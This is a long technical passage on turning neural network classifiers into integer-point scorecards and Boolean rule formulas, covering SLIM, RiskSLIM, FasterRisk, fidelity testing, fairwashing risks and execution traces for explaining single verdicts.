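Three related programs search for good whole-number points without relying on simple rounding. They were designed to learn from real outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease, but like the rule learners, they also work on a network's labels.

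The first is SLIM, short for Supersparse Linear Integer Model. As Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, define it, SLIM looks for the points with the smallest value of

(share of examples misclassified) + C₀ × (number of variables) + ε × (sum of the sizes of the points)

The points must be whole numbers in a fixed range, such as −10 to 10. C₀ is the most accuracy that SLIM will give up to remove a variable, like the penalty for each literal in a formula. The last term is too small to affect accuracy or the number of variables. It only breaks ties, so that SLIM picks points of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2.

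SLIM is an integer programme, so its solution is provably optimal if the solver finishes. The user can impose strict limits, such as a maximum rate of false alarms. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a sleep apnoea screening scorecard using SLIM, and report that the method can produce accurate, short scorecards in minutes. Ustun and colleagues reported in 2013 that SLIM can handle datasets with thousands of examples and tens to hundreds of variables.

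When the labels come from a network, the share misclassified is 1 minus fidelity, so SLIM maximises fidelity, which is usually what an auditor wants. However, its loss does not depend on the size of the margin. A total just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it, so the scorecard may perform poorly if someone later moves the threshold.

RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin developed next, replaces the share misclassified with the average log loss, so that the totals can serve as probabilities. It still charges C₀ for each variable and allows only whole-number points, typically from −5 to 5. The log loss is curved, which integer-programming software handles badly, but it has the shape of a single bowl. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point therefore lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM uses this as follows:

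1. Calculate the true log loss and its slope for some set of points, which gives one plane.
2. Use the highest of the planes found so far as an estimate of the loss. This estimate is never too high.
3. Minimise the estimate plus the charge for variables over a region of possible points, allowing fractions. If the answer contains fractions, split the region in two. If it doesn't, add a new plane there.
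4. Discard any region whose lowest estimate is worse than the best scorecard found so far, and repeat.

The optimality gap is the difference between the objective value of the best scorecard found and the lowest value still possible. A gap of zero proves that the scorecard is the best available. When a scorecard fits badly, the gap helps show whether the search failed or the scorecard's form is too restrictive. In an audit, a gap of zero and a high log loss would show that no scorecard with those variables and that range of points could fit the network's labels much better.

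The search can be slow. On an artificial problem with 20 variables and 50,000 examples, RiskSLIM found a scorecard within 10% of the best value in nine minutes and the best one after nearly four hours. Ustun and Rudin also compared RiskSLIM with three common ways of rounding a logistic regression, on six public data sets with at most five variables. One, rescaled rounding, multiplies the weights so that the largest is 5 before rounding. Another, unit weighting, turns every remaining weight into +1 or −1.

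Each cell of the next table gives the AUC, then the calibration error. The AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive example has the higher total. The calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probability for a total and the share of examples with that total that are positive.

| Data set | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | Unit weights | RiskSLIM |
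|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.814, 25.4% | 0.854, 2.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.842, 8.5% | 0.843, 5.0% |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.890, 22.1% | 0.951, 8.0% | 0.969, 19.9% | 0.989, 1.8% |
| Rearrest | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.698, 21.8% | 0.699, 2.4% |
| Spam emails | 0.620, 15.0% | 0.875, 29.5% | 0.861, 33.4% | 0.928, 11.7% |
| Marketing calls | 0.574, 2.6% | 0.700, 11.2% | 0.715, 6.2% | 0.760, 1.3% |

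RiskSLIM's advantage in ranking is small on some data sets, and rescaled rounding ranks slightly better on breast cancer. RiskSLIM's advantage in calibration is much larger. Within the 20-minute limit, it proved its scorecard optimal only for breast cancer and mushrooms, and the optimality gap for spam was still 27.8%.

FasterRisk gives up that proof in return for speed. Liu and colleagues split the work into three stages:

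1. Build up a model with fractional weights one variable at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each size. This makes it less likely than a greedy search to lose a good combination early.
2. Swap single variables in and out to collect other models whose log loss is at most 30% higher.
3. For each model, try 20 multipliers and round the weights one after another, choosing each rounding to offset the errors made so far. Keep the multiplier with the lowest log loss.

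The rounding in the last stage has a proven limit. For n examples, the increase in total log loss is at most

√( n · Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢ xᵢⱼ)² · uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) )

where xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j in example i, uⱼ is the fractional part of its weight, and lᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how fast that example's loss can change. The sum includes the intercept. A weight that is already whole adds nothing, and a fractional part of one half adds the most. For the three cues with a multiplier of 5, the limit is zero. It covers only the damage from rounding and doesn't promise that the first stage chose the best variables.

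FasterRisk had higher AUCs than RiskSLIM on the six data sets that Liu and colleagues plot, and generally took much less time. With a limit of 15 minutes, RiskSLIM failed to finish for more than two variables on the COMPAS data and for more than one on credit data from the company FICO. Variables in both data sets are highly correlated. RiskSLIM still did worse than FasterRisk when the limit was extended to an hour.

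Liu and colleagues credit the multipliers, which enlarge the set of models that FasterRisk can consider. In RiskSLIM, each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. FasterRisk divides the total by the multiplier, so with a multiplier of 2, each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order or signs, so for a surrogate that outputs only a yes-or-no decision, the multiplier adds no decisions beyond those that whole-number points can already produce. It still helps FasterRisk find better points.

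### What changes with a network's labels

All of these results are for real outcomes, so they don't measure fidelity to a network. Three practical differences are easy to foresee.

Labeling examples takes little compute, so the samples can be very large. RiskSLIM suits large samples because its work on the data grows linearly with the number of examples. SLIM needs a separate unknown for each example, so large samples take a lot of compute. But queries with the same variable values and label can be merged into one case with a count, which reduces a million queries on 16 binary variables to at most 131,072 distinct cases.

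Outliers also mean something different in distillation. Ustun and Rudin consider it an advantage of SLIM that a few extreme examples can't pull its points away from the rest, which is sensible when those examples may be recording errors. But an auditor is partly looking for the network's strange decisions, so it's worth listing the disagreements between the scorecard and the network with the largest margins after the fit.

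The scorecard's probabilities estimate how likely the network is to flag an email. If a total of 3 corresponds to 70%, the network flags about 70% of emails with that total, which can differ from the share that are spam.

### Simplifying an equation into points

Weights, variables and cut-points can all lose information on the way to a scorecard. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured these losses separately. They began with a readable equation rather than a network. It multiplies the input features together, each raised to a fitted power:

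z = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … · x_m^β_m

Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum, in which the exponents are the weights. One such equation for predicting loan defaults contains 42 features, too many to read comfortably. Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified their equations in four ways:

- The pruned equation keeps only the features with the largest exponents.
- The directional rule also replaces each exponent with +1 or −1, but still uses the exact feature values.
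- The scorecard replaces each feature with a yes-or-no condition, such as "high credit use", and gives it 1 to 5 points.
- The tally gives every condition one point.

In the paper's example, credit use has an exponent of 1.4, months employed −0.9 and age −0.4. The sign determines whether high or low values count as risky. The scorecard sets the largest exponent to 5 points and scales the others to match, so 0.9 becomes 5 × 0.9 / 1.4 = 3.2, rounded to 3 points, and 0.4 becomes 1 point. An applicant with high credit use and a short time in work scores 8 points, above the threshold of 6, and meets two conditions, which is enough for the tally to flag them too. A young applicant with a short time in work and low credit use also meets two conditions but scores only 4 points, so only the tally flags them.

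The researchers tested each version on four financial data sets. They measured performance by PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the share of positive cases for a random one. They measured fidelity by Kendall's τ_b, which compares the order of two sets of scores and is 1 when the orders agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It does not measure the share of matching verdicts. Each cell gives PR-AUC and then τ_b.

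| Data set (share positive) | Full equation | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (10.1%) | 0.886, 1.00 | 0.885, 0.85 | 0.642, 0.57 | 0.329, 0.21 | 0.300, 0.20 |
| Online shopping fraud (9.4%) | 0.647, 1.00 | 0.647, 0.85 | 0.639, 0.83 | 0.333, 0.67 | 0.291, 0.66 |
| Credit default (22.1%) | 0.380, 1.00 | 0.377, 0.82 | 0.381, 0.74 | 0.303, 0.38 | 0.334, 0.53 |
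| Card fraud (0.17%) | 0.677, 1.00 | 0.675, 0.70 | 0.621, 0.61 | 0.018, 0.26 | 0.017, 0.41 |

Pruning barely reduced performance, even though it changed the ranking noticeably. It also seems to have kept the features that mattered, since a version that kept only the largest exponents after every training step selected the same features on three data sets and nearly the same ones on the fourth. The researchers used this version because their usual L1 penalty, combined with gradually adjusted exponents, didn't reliably produce exact zeros.

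The largest losses came from turning measurements into yes-or-no conditions. On the loan data, PR-AUC fell from 0.885 for the pruned equation to 0.329 for the scorecard. The points seem to matter much less, since the scorecard's PR-AUC was only 0.029 higher than the plain tally's on the loan data and was lower on credit default.

These figures don't show the best a scorecard could do, because Lumadjeng and colleagues deliberately fixed every cut-point at the feature's median. About half of all cases therefore meet each condition, which makes the conditions poorly suited to finding fraud that occurs in 0.17% of transactions. The loan equation also depends roughly on the ratio of interest received to total payments, which separate median cut-points can't capture. In one fitted version, interest received has an exponent of 1.92 and total payments −1.77, so their product is close to a power of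 that ratio. Two borrowers can be above both medians and have very different ratios. A single condition on the ratio would probably have preserved much more than the two separate ones.

A neural network could lose more than this equation did, because it needn't resemble a weighted sum. But J-Miner's variables are yes-or-no facts from the start, so fitting its scorecard doesn't require turning measurements into conditions first. However, readers rated all the simplified versions easier to understand than the pruned equation.

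### When the points mislead

A scorecard can have high fidelity and still misrepresent a variable's effect. Suppose "cash" and "money" nearly always appear together. Points of +1 and +1 give the same total as +3 and −1 whenever both words appear, so only the few messages containing just one of them can show which points are right. Refitting on a new sample of queries may change the points for "money" from positive (evidence of spam) to negative (evidence against it), with hardly any change in fidelity.

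A negative weight on a variable that is on more often in flagged messages is a warning of this, and refitting on several samples will show whether the sign is stable. Gao and colleagues found that all 96 variables in their six two-class scorecards kept the same direction of association with the network's labels on new inputs. This supports the direction of each variable alone, but it doesn't test the signs of weights fitted together. A squared penalty favors the even split, because the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 for that split and 3² + 1² = 10 for the other. RiskSLIM can instead include a rule that allows only one of the two variables. Opposite signs aren't always a mistake, though, since the loan equation needs them to express its ratio.

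The choice of variables may be unstable even when the signs are stable. Liu and colleagues show two five-variable scorecards for breast cancer biopsies. One uses an oval shape, at −2 points, and the other replaces it with age 45 or over, at +1. Their test AUCs are 0.853 and 0.859. Someone who saw only the second might conclude that an oval shape was irrelevant. FasterRisk returns a collection of such scorecards, which makes it easier to see which variables appear in nearly all of them.

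A bad cut-point produces a different pattern of disagreements. If the variable is "age 60 or over" but the network's flag rate rises steadily from 45 to 75, disagreements will collect on both sides of 60. A second cut-point can fix this, as in the breast cancer scorecard that gives 1 point from age 45 and another 3 from age 60. Each extra cut-point counts as one of the allowed variables.

The totals can also imply the wrong probabilities. Class weights cause this even before rounding. If the network flags 10% of emails, J-Miner's weights multiply the odds of a flag by nine, so a total of 0 implies a 50% chance of a flag when the true figure is about 10%. Tests with equal numbers of each class wouldn't reveal this error. Rescaling has a similar effect. In the example with three cues, a total of 0.2 meant a probability of 55%. Multiplying by 5 makes the total 1, which would mean 73% unless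 someone divides it by 5 before converting it to a probability.

Stretching or shifting the probabilities corrects errors like these. It can't help when a higher total goes with a lower rate of positive cases, which Ustun and Rudin observed in some of their rounded scorecards. Good calibration alone is also weak evidence that a scorecard is good. The marketing scorecard with no variables had a calibration error of only 0.6% on its training data, because it gave everyone roughly the average probability. Lumadjeng and colleagues' card-fraud scorecard had a calibration error that rounded to zero after recalibration, but its PR-AUC was 0.018.

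## Measuring how faithfully each form reproduces the network

A surrogate usually matches the network better on the queries used to build it than on new inputs. For example, the best two-variable scorecards that Gao and colleagues found by exhaustive search averaged 84.5% agreement with the network on the queries used to choose them and 82.1% on new texts. A larger search is more likely to find a candidate that matches well by chance, and J-Miner selects each of its five-literal formulas as the best of up to 68 million candidates.

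### The test protocol

A sound measurement takes a few precautions:

1. Freeze the variables, the formula and the weights before looking at any test input.
2. Test on inputs that neither the surrogate nor the network learned from.
3. Report the majority baseline, which is the fidelity of always giving the network's most common class.
4. Run competing surrogates on the same inputs and compare them input by input.
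5. Compare surrogates of similar size.

Whether 75% fidelity is good depends on the majority baseline. On sarcastic headlines, J-Miner's scorecard had 75.0% fidelity and the baseline was 54.8%, so the scorecard achieved (75.0 − 54.8) / (100 − 54.8), or 45%, of the possible improvement over the baseline. On the task with seven kinds of voice request, the baseline was only 14.0%, so a scorecard with 86.3% fidelity achieved 84% of the possible improvement.

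Comparing two surrogates input by input shows how far to trust a small difference between them. Suppose surrogate A agrees with the network on 15 more of 600 inputs than surrogate B does. If those 15 are the only inputs where one agrees and the other doesn't, the lead is very unlikely to be luck. If A alone agrees on 109 inputs and B alone on 94, the same lead could easily be luck. McNemar's test uses only these two counts. The paired bootstrap draws new test sets at random from the old one, recalculates the difference each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Gao and colleagues used both methods to compare scorecards built from internal variables with scorecards built from literal words, but published no such test of formulas against scorecards.

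### Formulas against scorecards

J-Miner provides a direct comparison of the two forms, because Gao and colleagues fitted both to the same networks' labels using the same 16 variables. The table gives fidelity on 300 new spam messages and on 600 new texts for each of the other tasks. The smaller scorecards use only the top-ranked variables.

| Task | Majority baseline | Formula, up to 5 literals | Scorecard, 4 variables | Scorecard, 8 variables | Scorecard, 16 variables |
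|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Tweet sentiment | 56.2% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 86.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 53.6% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% |

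The 16-variable scorecards agreed with the network more often than the formulas did on every task, by 2.8 percentage points on average. Film reviews and sarcasm account for 71 of the 101 extra agreements.

The published totals are enough to test the scorecard's lead on film reviews. The formula disagreed with the network on 100 reviews and the scorecard on 63. Even if they never missed the same review, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. On sarcasm, the formula missed 184 inputs and the scorecard 150, a borderline result if no misses overlapped. With 30 shared misses, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and two surrogates built from the same variables probably share more than that. On the other four tasks combined, the scorecards led by 30 inputs out of 2,100, and their lead on any one task could be due to chance.

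The scorecards' lead disappears on the three tasks with more than two classes. The formulas agreed with the network on eight more of the 600 HateXplain posts than the scorecards did (67.3% against 66.0%), on one more of the 665 requests in the seven-class voice task, and on two fewer of the 297 in the three-class voice task. This may be because the five-literal limit applies to each class separately on these tasks, so a seven-class surrogate can have up to 35 literals.

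### Form or size

A formula with five literals can use at most five variables, so comparing it with a 16-variable scorecard mixes the effects of form and size. Scorecards with four variables averaged 85.0% and those with eight averaged 87.1%, so the formulas' 86.0% is about what a scorecard with five or six variables would achieve. On toxicity, the formula beat both smaller scorecards. Much of the 2.8-point gap may therefore be due to size.

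This comparison isn't exact either, because the search could pick any five of the 16 variables for a formula, while a four-variable scorecard had to use the top four. J-Miner also allows each variable to appear only once and ranks variables one at a time. Both restrictions probably lowered the formulas' fidelity, since they make it harder to capture decisions that depend on combinations of variables. But Gao and colleagues selected the formulas directly for fidelity, while the scorecards minimised a log loss that only approximates it.

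The spam results provide very little evidence about either form, because a single variable matched the network on 95.0% of new messages, and a formula with one literal is the same as a scorecard with one variable.

All these figures come from one preprint. Gao and colleagues also tested scorecards on five larger networks, of up to about 4 billion weights, and found fidelities between 77.3% and 94.2%. However, they report formulas only for the network with 0.8 billion weights. A better test would select the terms of both forms freely from the same candidates, plot fidelity against size for each form, and repeat this on several networks. For now, the results support only the claim that sixteen weighted variables match these small networks somewhat better than five literals do.

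### Agreement without copying

A surrogate and a network often agree simply because both are right, so high fidelity doesn't show that the surrogate has copied anything from the network. The networks in J-Miner's two-class tasks were 92.0% accurate on average, so a classifier that always gave the true label would agree with them 92.0% of the time. That is higher than the average fidelity of either form, yet this classifier would reproduce none of the networks' mistakes.

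J-Miner's scorecards still had 88.7% fidelity when Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the true labels, but the variables still came from the network. Lal and Mithal ran a cleaner test alongside NN2Rules. They trained some decision trees on the network's labels and others on the true labels, without using the network for the second group.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | Fidelity, tree from true labels | Fidelity, tree from network's labels | On network's mistakes, tree from true labels | On network's mistakes, tree from network's labels |
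|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 82.0% | 93.6% | 79.8% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 96.2% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 46.2% | 38.5% |

On nursery admissions, a tree trained on the true labels agreed with the network exactly as often as one trained on the network's labels. On adult income, the difference was 0.8 points. Distillation made a large difference only on contraception, where the network was wrong about a third of the time, so its labels differed most from the true ones. On three of the four data sets, the trees trained on true labels also repeated most of the network's mistakes, presumably because they had learned the same misleading patterns as the network.

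Published figures can sometimes show that a surrogate copies the network's mistakes. If its fidelity is higher than the network's accuracy, it must reproduce some of them. On toxicity, the network was 85.5% accurate, while the formula's fidelity was 89.5% and the scorecard's 90.5%, so both copied some mistakes. On film reviews, the network was 94.5% accurate and neither form's fidelity came close to that, so overall agreement can't be used to tell whether they copied any.

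### Reproducing the network's mistakes

The more direct test is to look only at inputs the network gets wrong, as Gao and colleagues did with the 281 mistakes mentioned earlier. They counted repeated mistakes only for scorecards, but the counts for formulas follow from other figures in the paper. With two classes, a surrogate and a network disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

shared mistakes = (network's mistakes + surrogate's mistakes − disagreements) / 2

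On the toxicity task, the network made 87 mistakes, the formula made 94, and they disagreed 63 times, so they shared (87 + 94 − 63) / 2 = 59 mistakes. The same calculation gives the published counts for scorecards on all six tasks.

| Task | Network's mistakes | Repeated by formula | Repeated by scorecard | Repeated by literal-word scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
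| Tweet sentiment | 57 | 32 | 39 | 28 |
| Formality | 31 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Film reviews | 33 | 19 | 21 | 18 |
| Toxicity | 87 | 59 | 62 | 51 |
| Sarcasm | 67 | 35 | 37 | 24 |
| Total | 281 | 174 (61.9%) | 186 (66.2%) | 143 (50.9%) |

The literal-word scorecards did no better than chance, since tossing a coin would also repeat about half of the mistakes. The scorecards built from internal variables did clearly better than the literal-word ones (McNemar p = 0.00015). Formulas repeated 12 fewer mistakes than scorecards, but the formulas' smaller size could easily explain this.

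A bad surrogate can do well on this test because, in a two-class task, any wrong label on an input the network misclassifies repeats the network's mistake. A surrogate that was wrong about every input would repeat all 281 of the network's mistakes. These figures should therefore be read alongside fidelity on the inputs the network gets right, which was 90.0% for the scorecards, 87.0% for the formulas and 71.6% for the literal-word scorecards. All three match the network much less often on its mistakes, which are the cases an auditor most wants explained.

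Some of the repeated mistakes are probably on texts that would fool any classifier or texts whose "true" label is wrong. One way to measure this would be to train a second network separately on the same examples. If the second network repeated 60% of the first network's mistakes, a surrogate that repeated 66% would have captured little that was specific to the first.

### Predicting the effect of a change

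Another way to test a surrogate is to change an input and see whether the network responds as the surrogate predicts. In the deletion experiment described earlier, the network's score moved in the scorecard's predicted direction for an average of 60.9% of texts across the six tasks, compared with 48.5% after random deletions of the same length.

The advantage over random deletion was largest on toxicity, at 21.5 points, and smallest on sarcasm, at 6.7. Its 95% interval was above zero on every task, so the scorecards contain some information about what changes the network's output. But on film reviews the predicted direction was right only 51.5% of the time. The test measures the direction of the change but not its size, and it covers only 63% of the test texts. Some of the others had no active variable, and some would have lost at least half their words.

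Gao and colleagues ran this experiment only with scorecards. A formula has no total, so it predicts only whether the verdict will flip. The equivalent test would delete the words behind a literal that the formula's verdict depends on, and count how often the network changes its class. This test is harder to pass, because a deletion can shift the network's score a lot without changing the class.

### Four criteria for a faithful surrogate

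*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these tests into one standard. It studies three networks, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, which read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the proposed surrogate is a vote among the labelled rows, each weighted by the attention the network gives it at one layer. For TabICLv2, the surrogate averages the network's internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest. Both surrogates are simple to state, but a person couldn't apply them by hand.

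A surrogate counts as faithful if it meets four criteria:

- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
- Its verdicts agree with the network's at a Cohen's κ of at least 0.8.
- It still holds after an intervention on the network that preserves only the components the surrogate refers to.

Cohen's κ corrects agreement for chance. If p is the fidelity and e is the agreement expected from two classifiers that use each class equally often but choose at random, then

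κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

With two equally common classes, e is 0.5 and a κ of 0.8 requires 90% fidelity. If 95% of inputs belong to one class, e is about 0.905 and the same κ requires 98.1%.

The surrogates met all four criteria on 40 of 49 data sets for TabPFNv2 and on 43 for TabICLv2. Biloš and colleagues say that Mitra's surrogate falls short because it is on average 4.5 points less accurate than the network. But their comparison of surrogates gives an average gap of 5.0 points for TabPFNv2, so its failures on the other nine data sets must be large. The difference between Mitra and TabPFNv2 therefore looks less clear than it does from the researchers' verdicts. Biloš and colleagues call the thresholds conventional and report that moderate changes to the correlation and accuracy limits alter the counts by only a few data sets.

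J-Miner's published figures cover two of these criteria, κ and accuracy. The 16-variable scorecards pass both on spam, formality and toxicity, but the formulas pass both only on spam. On formality, the formula's accuracy is more than 3 points below the network's, and on toxicity its fidelity is slightly too low. The criterion for probabilities suits scorecards better, because a formula outputs only a verdict and can't distinguish a 51% case from a 99% one. Neither form has passed the fourth criterion, because Gao and colleagues deleted parts of the text rather than changing the network.

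Biloš and colleagues also tested each surrogate against the network it was not meant to imitate. The class-average surrogate was 33.1 points less accurate than TabPFNv2, and the voting surrogate was 39.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2, although the two networks are about equally accurate. Anyone with a formula or scorecard could run the same test using a second network trained for the same task. If the surrogate matches both networks equally well, it probably describes the task more than it describes either network.

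### Inputs unlike the fitting data

Every J-Miner figure above comes from test texts of the same kind as the texts used for fitting. Gao and colleagues call their rules "distribution-bounded approximations". Kodavanti and colleagues trained medical networks on patients whose measurements lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, used NeuroRule to fit rules to the networks' labels, and then tested both the networks and the rules on patients with extreme values.

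The rules were more accurate than the networks on these unusual patients in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 15 points. Kodavanti and colleagues present this as a strength, and suggest that the rules captured general principles and left out noise. That may be right for someone choosing a classifier, but the difference in accuracy also shows that the rules don't reproduce the networks' behavior on these patients, which makes them a less reliable guide to how the networks work.

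The largest difference was in one of the breast cancer comparisons, where the network was 75.9% accurate on unusual patients and the rules were 90.9% accurate. The two must have disagreed on at least 15.0% of these patients, and could have disagreed on as many as 33.2% if they never misclassified the same patient. Fidelity was therefore between 66.8% and 85.0%, down from 94.7% on ordinary patients. A doctor could learn a sensible way to classify unusual patients from the rules, but couldn't tell from them that the network misclassified nearly a quarter of those patients.

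A surrogate can also understate how well the network generalises. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examines simplified copies of language models, made for example by compressing the internal vectors that control which words the model attends to. The copies behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but matched them less well on unfamiliar kinds, including programming languages that the models hadn't seen in training. They often did worse than the originals on this unfamiliar data. Although these copies aren't rules or scorecards, the same limit applies to testing any surrogate. We can't tell from its fidelity on familiar inputs whether it will overstate or understate the network's performance on new ones.

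Fidelity is easy to monitor because it doesn't require true labels. The operator can run both the network and the surrogate on a random sample of incoming cases and count the disagreements. If there are none in 300 cases, the operator can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 1%. This check detects gradual changes in the inputs but will usually miss a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 messages.

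### Surrogates that hide discrimination

A surrogate can also have high overall fidelity while misrepresenting how the network treats a small group. Suppose a network decides on 1,000 loan applications, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A surrogate that approves 20 more people from group B but otherwise matches every decision has 98% fidelity. Yet it approves 60% of both groups, so it doesn't show the 20-point gap in the network's approval rates.

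In general, removing a gap in approval rates requires disagreement on at least

(size of the gap) × (smaller group's share of the inputs)

so the smaller the group, the easier the gap is to hide. The arithmetic is the same for formulas and scorecards, although a simple surrogate may be unable to change exactly those 20 decisions without changing others.

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) shows that a company could do this deliberately. Its program, LaundryML, generates many rule lists that approximate an unfair model and searches for ones that look fair. On real data sets, it found lists with high fidelity that were considerably less unfair than the model they were supposed to explain. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), repeats the attack with several data sets, models and definitions of fairness, and measures the fidelity of rule lists that are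 50% less unfair than the original model. The attack exploits what Vidal and Ferry call the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform almost equally well while relying on different features, so whoever publishes the surrogate can choose the most flattering one.

Ordinary fitting could have the same result without any intent to deceive. If describing the treatment of group B takes two more literals, and each literal is penalized as much as 15 disagreements, a program will omit both literals when this adds only 20 disagreements, because including them would add a penalty of 30.

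The simplest remedy is to report fidelity for each group. In the loan example it is 100% for group A and 80% for group B, which reveals the problem. An auditor who can query the network should also calculate its approval rates directly, since that requires no surrogate. An auditor who receives only the surrogate and a single fidelity figure from the company can't do either check. A high figure is then no evidence of fair treatment, and the auditor needs access to the network, or at least to its decisions on a sample that the company didn't choose.

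### Exact equivalence and its cost

A surrogate that matches the network on every possible input can't hide anything in these ways. NN2Rules guarantees such a match, but its lists can be long. The one for predicting income has 12,802 rules. The shortened list of 553 rules keeps part of the guarantee. Each remaining rule is exact, so whenever one predicts a high income, the network does too. The list and the network disagree only when no rule applies and the list defaults to a low income while the network predicts a high one. An auditor can therefore trust the list's high-income predictions and check the default ones against the network.

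It may be possible to check a much shorter, inexact surrogate against the network on every possible input. The income network reads nine features that each take a limited number of values, giving 108,864 combinations, and the cars network has 1,728. A computer can run the network and a five-literal formula on all of these and list every disagreement. The fidelity figure would have no sampling error, but it would count combinations that never occur as heavily as common ones, so it's better to weight them by how often they occur.

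Testing every input is impossible for J-Miner's networks because nobody can list every possible text message. Vidal and Ferry survey optimisation methods that can prove properties of a model without trying each input. They expect these methods to become more important in auditing, but acknowledge that they are still hard to apply to large models. For classifiers that read free text, the practical options are the sampled tests, with separate measurements for the network's mistakes, unusual inputs and small groups.

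## Running a rule or a scorecard on a single case

A fidelity figure describes hundreds of decisions, so it is little help to someone who wants to know how a filter decided that their email was spam. An execution trace can show this by recording the steps from the variables to the verdict. A formula and a scorecard produce quite different traces, even when they agree on every input.

### What a trace contains

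When a DNF flags an email, the trace can be as short as one AND group whose literals all hold. When it delivers an email, the trace has to account for every group, because any of them could have flagged it. Take the stricter spam filter:

(link AND NOT known sender) OR (money AND NOT known sender)

If a stranger sends a link, the first group explains the flag. If a stranger's email has no link and doesn't mention money, the trace must list two failed conditions, one from each group. If the sender is known, the trace needs only that fact, because it makes both groups false. A CNF has the opposite pattern, with short traces for delivered emails and longer ones for flagged emails.

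A rule list's trace runs from the top of the list to the first rule that applies. The five-rule list used earlier delivers known senders, flags attached programs, delivers newsletters, flags links and delivers everything else. For a stranger's email with a link and nothing else of interest, the trace is:

1. Known sender? No.
2. Program attached? No.
3. Newsletter? No.
4. Link? Yes, so flag.

The list delivers a stranger's newsletter even when it contains a link, so quoting only the fourth line would wrongly suggest that a link is always enough for a flag. A verdict from rule 100 depends on 99 earlier rules not applying, though some of them may be unnecessary for explaining it. Here the answer to the second question makes no difference, since an attached program would also have led to a flag.

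A scorecard's trace has one line per variable, whatever the verdict. For a stranger's email with a link and a mention of money, the original spam scorecard gives +2 for the link, +2 for money and 0 for a known sender. The total of 4 is one point above the threshold. Lines with zero points belong in the trace too. In this case the zero matters most, because a known sender would have scored −3 and the filter would have delivered the email.

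The tweet discussed earlier, "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", can be traced through both forms. Gao and colleagues give its total on J-Miner's scorecard as −2.255, a margin of 2.255 below the threshold of zero. The Boolean formula requires "bad" and "worse" to be off. Its trace can stop at those two because no value of "amazing" could make up for a failed requirement. The scorecard's trace also lists the points for "amazing", conflicting evidence that the formula's trace can leave out.

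### Three questions about a verdict

Someone who disputes a verdict may want more than the steps that led to it:

- **Which facts were enough?** A sufficient reason is a set of variable values that fixes the verdict whatever the other values are, and that contains no value it could do without. One input can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes.
- **What is the smallest change that would flip the verdict?** This is the counterfactual defined earlier, measured here by the number of variables that change.
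- **How close was it?** A scorecard has its margin. A formula has no total, but the number of changes in the smallest flip is a rough substitute.

A scorecard can answer all of these from one sorted list. For each variable, work out how many points the total would move towards the other verdict if that variable's value were reversed. Call this the variable's support for the verdict, and count it as zero if the reversal would move the total the other way. Then:

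1. Sort the variables by support, largest first.
2. For the smallest flip, reverse values from the top of the list until the total crosses the threshold.
3. For the smallest sufficient reason, set values aside from the bottom of the list for as long as their combined support couldn't carry the total across. The values that remain are the reason.

Suppose an email from a known sender contains a link and doesn't mention money. Its score on the spam scorecard is −3 + 2 = −1, so it is delivered. It would need four more points to be flagged.

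| Fact | Points now | Points if reversed | Support for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| No mention of money | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Link | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the sender adds only three points, so the smallest change that flips the decision also needs a mention of money. To find a sufficient reason, we set aside the link and then the absence of any mention of money. Together they could add only two points, so the known sender alone guarantees delivery. The absence of any mention of money would also have been enough, because a link alone can't reach the threshold.

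This works because each variable moves the total by the same amount whatever the others are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use the same property in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to show that checking the k most important values is enough to learn whether a scorecard's verdict has a sufficient reason of at most k values. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) prove that a program can find one sufficient reason for a linear classifier's verdict in log-linear time, about as long as sorting takes. It can then list the others, taking at most polynomial time to find each one. Earlier exact methods for naive Bayes classifiers could take exponential time.

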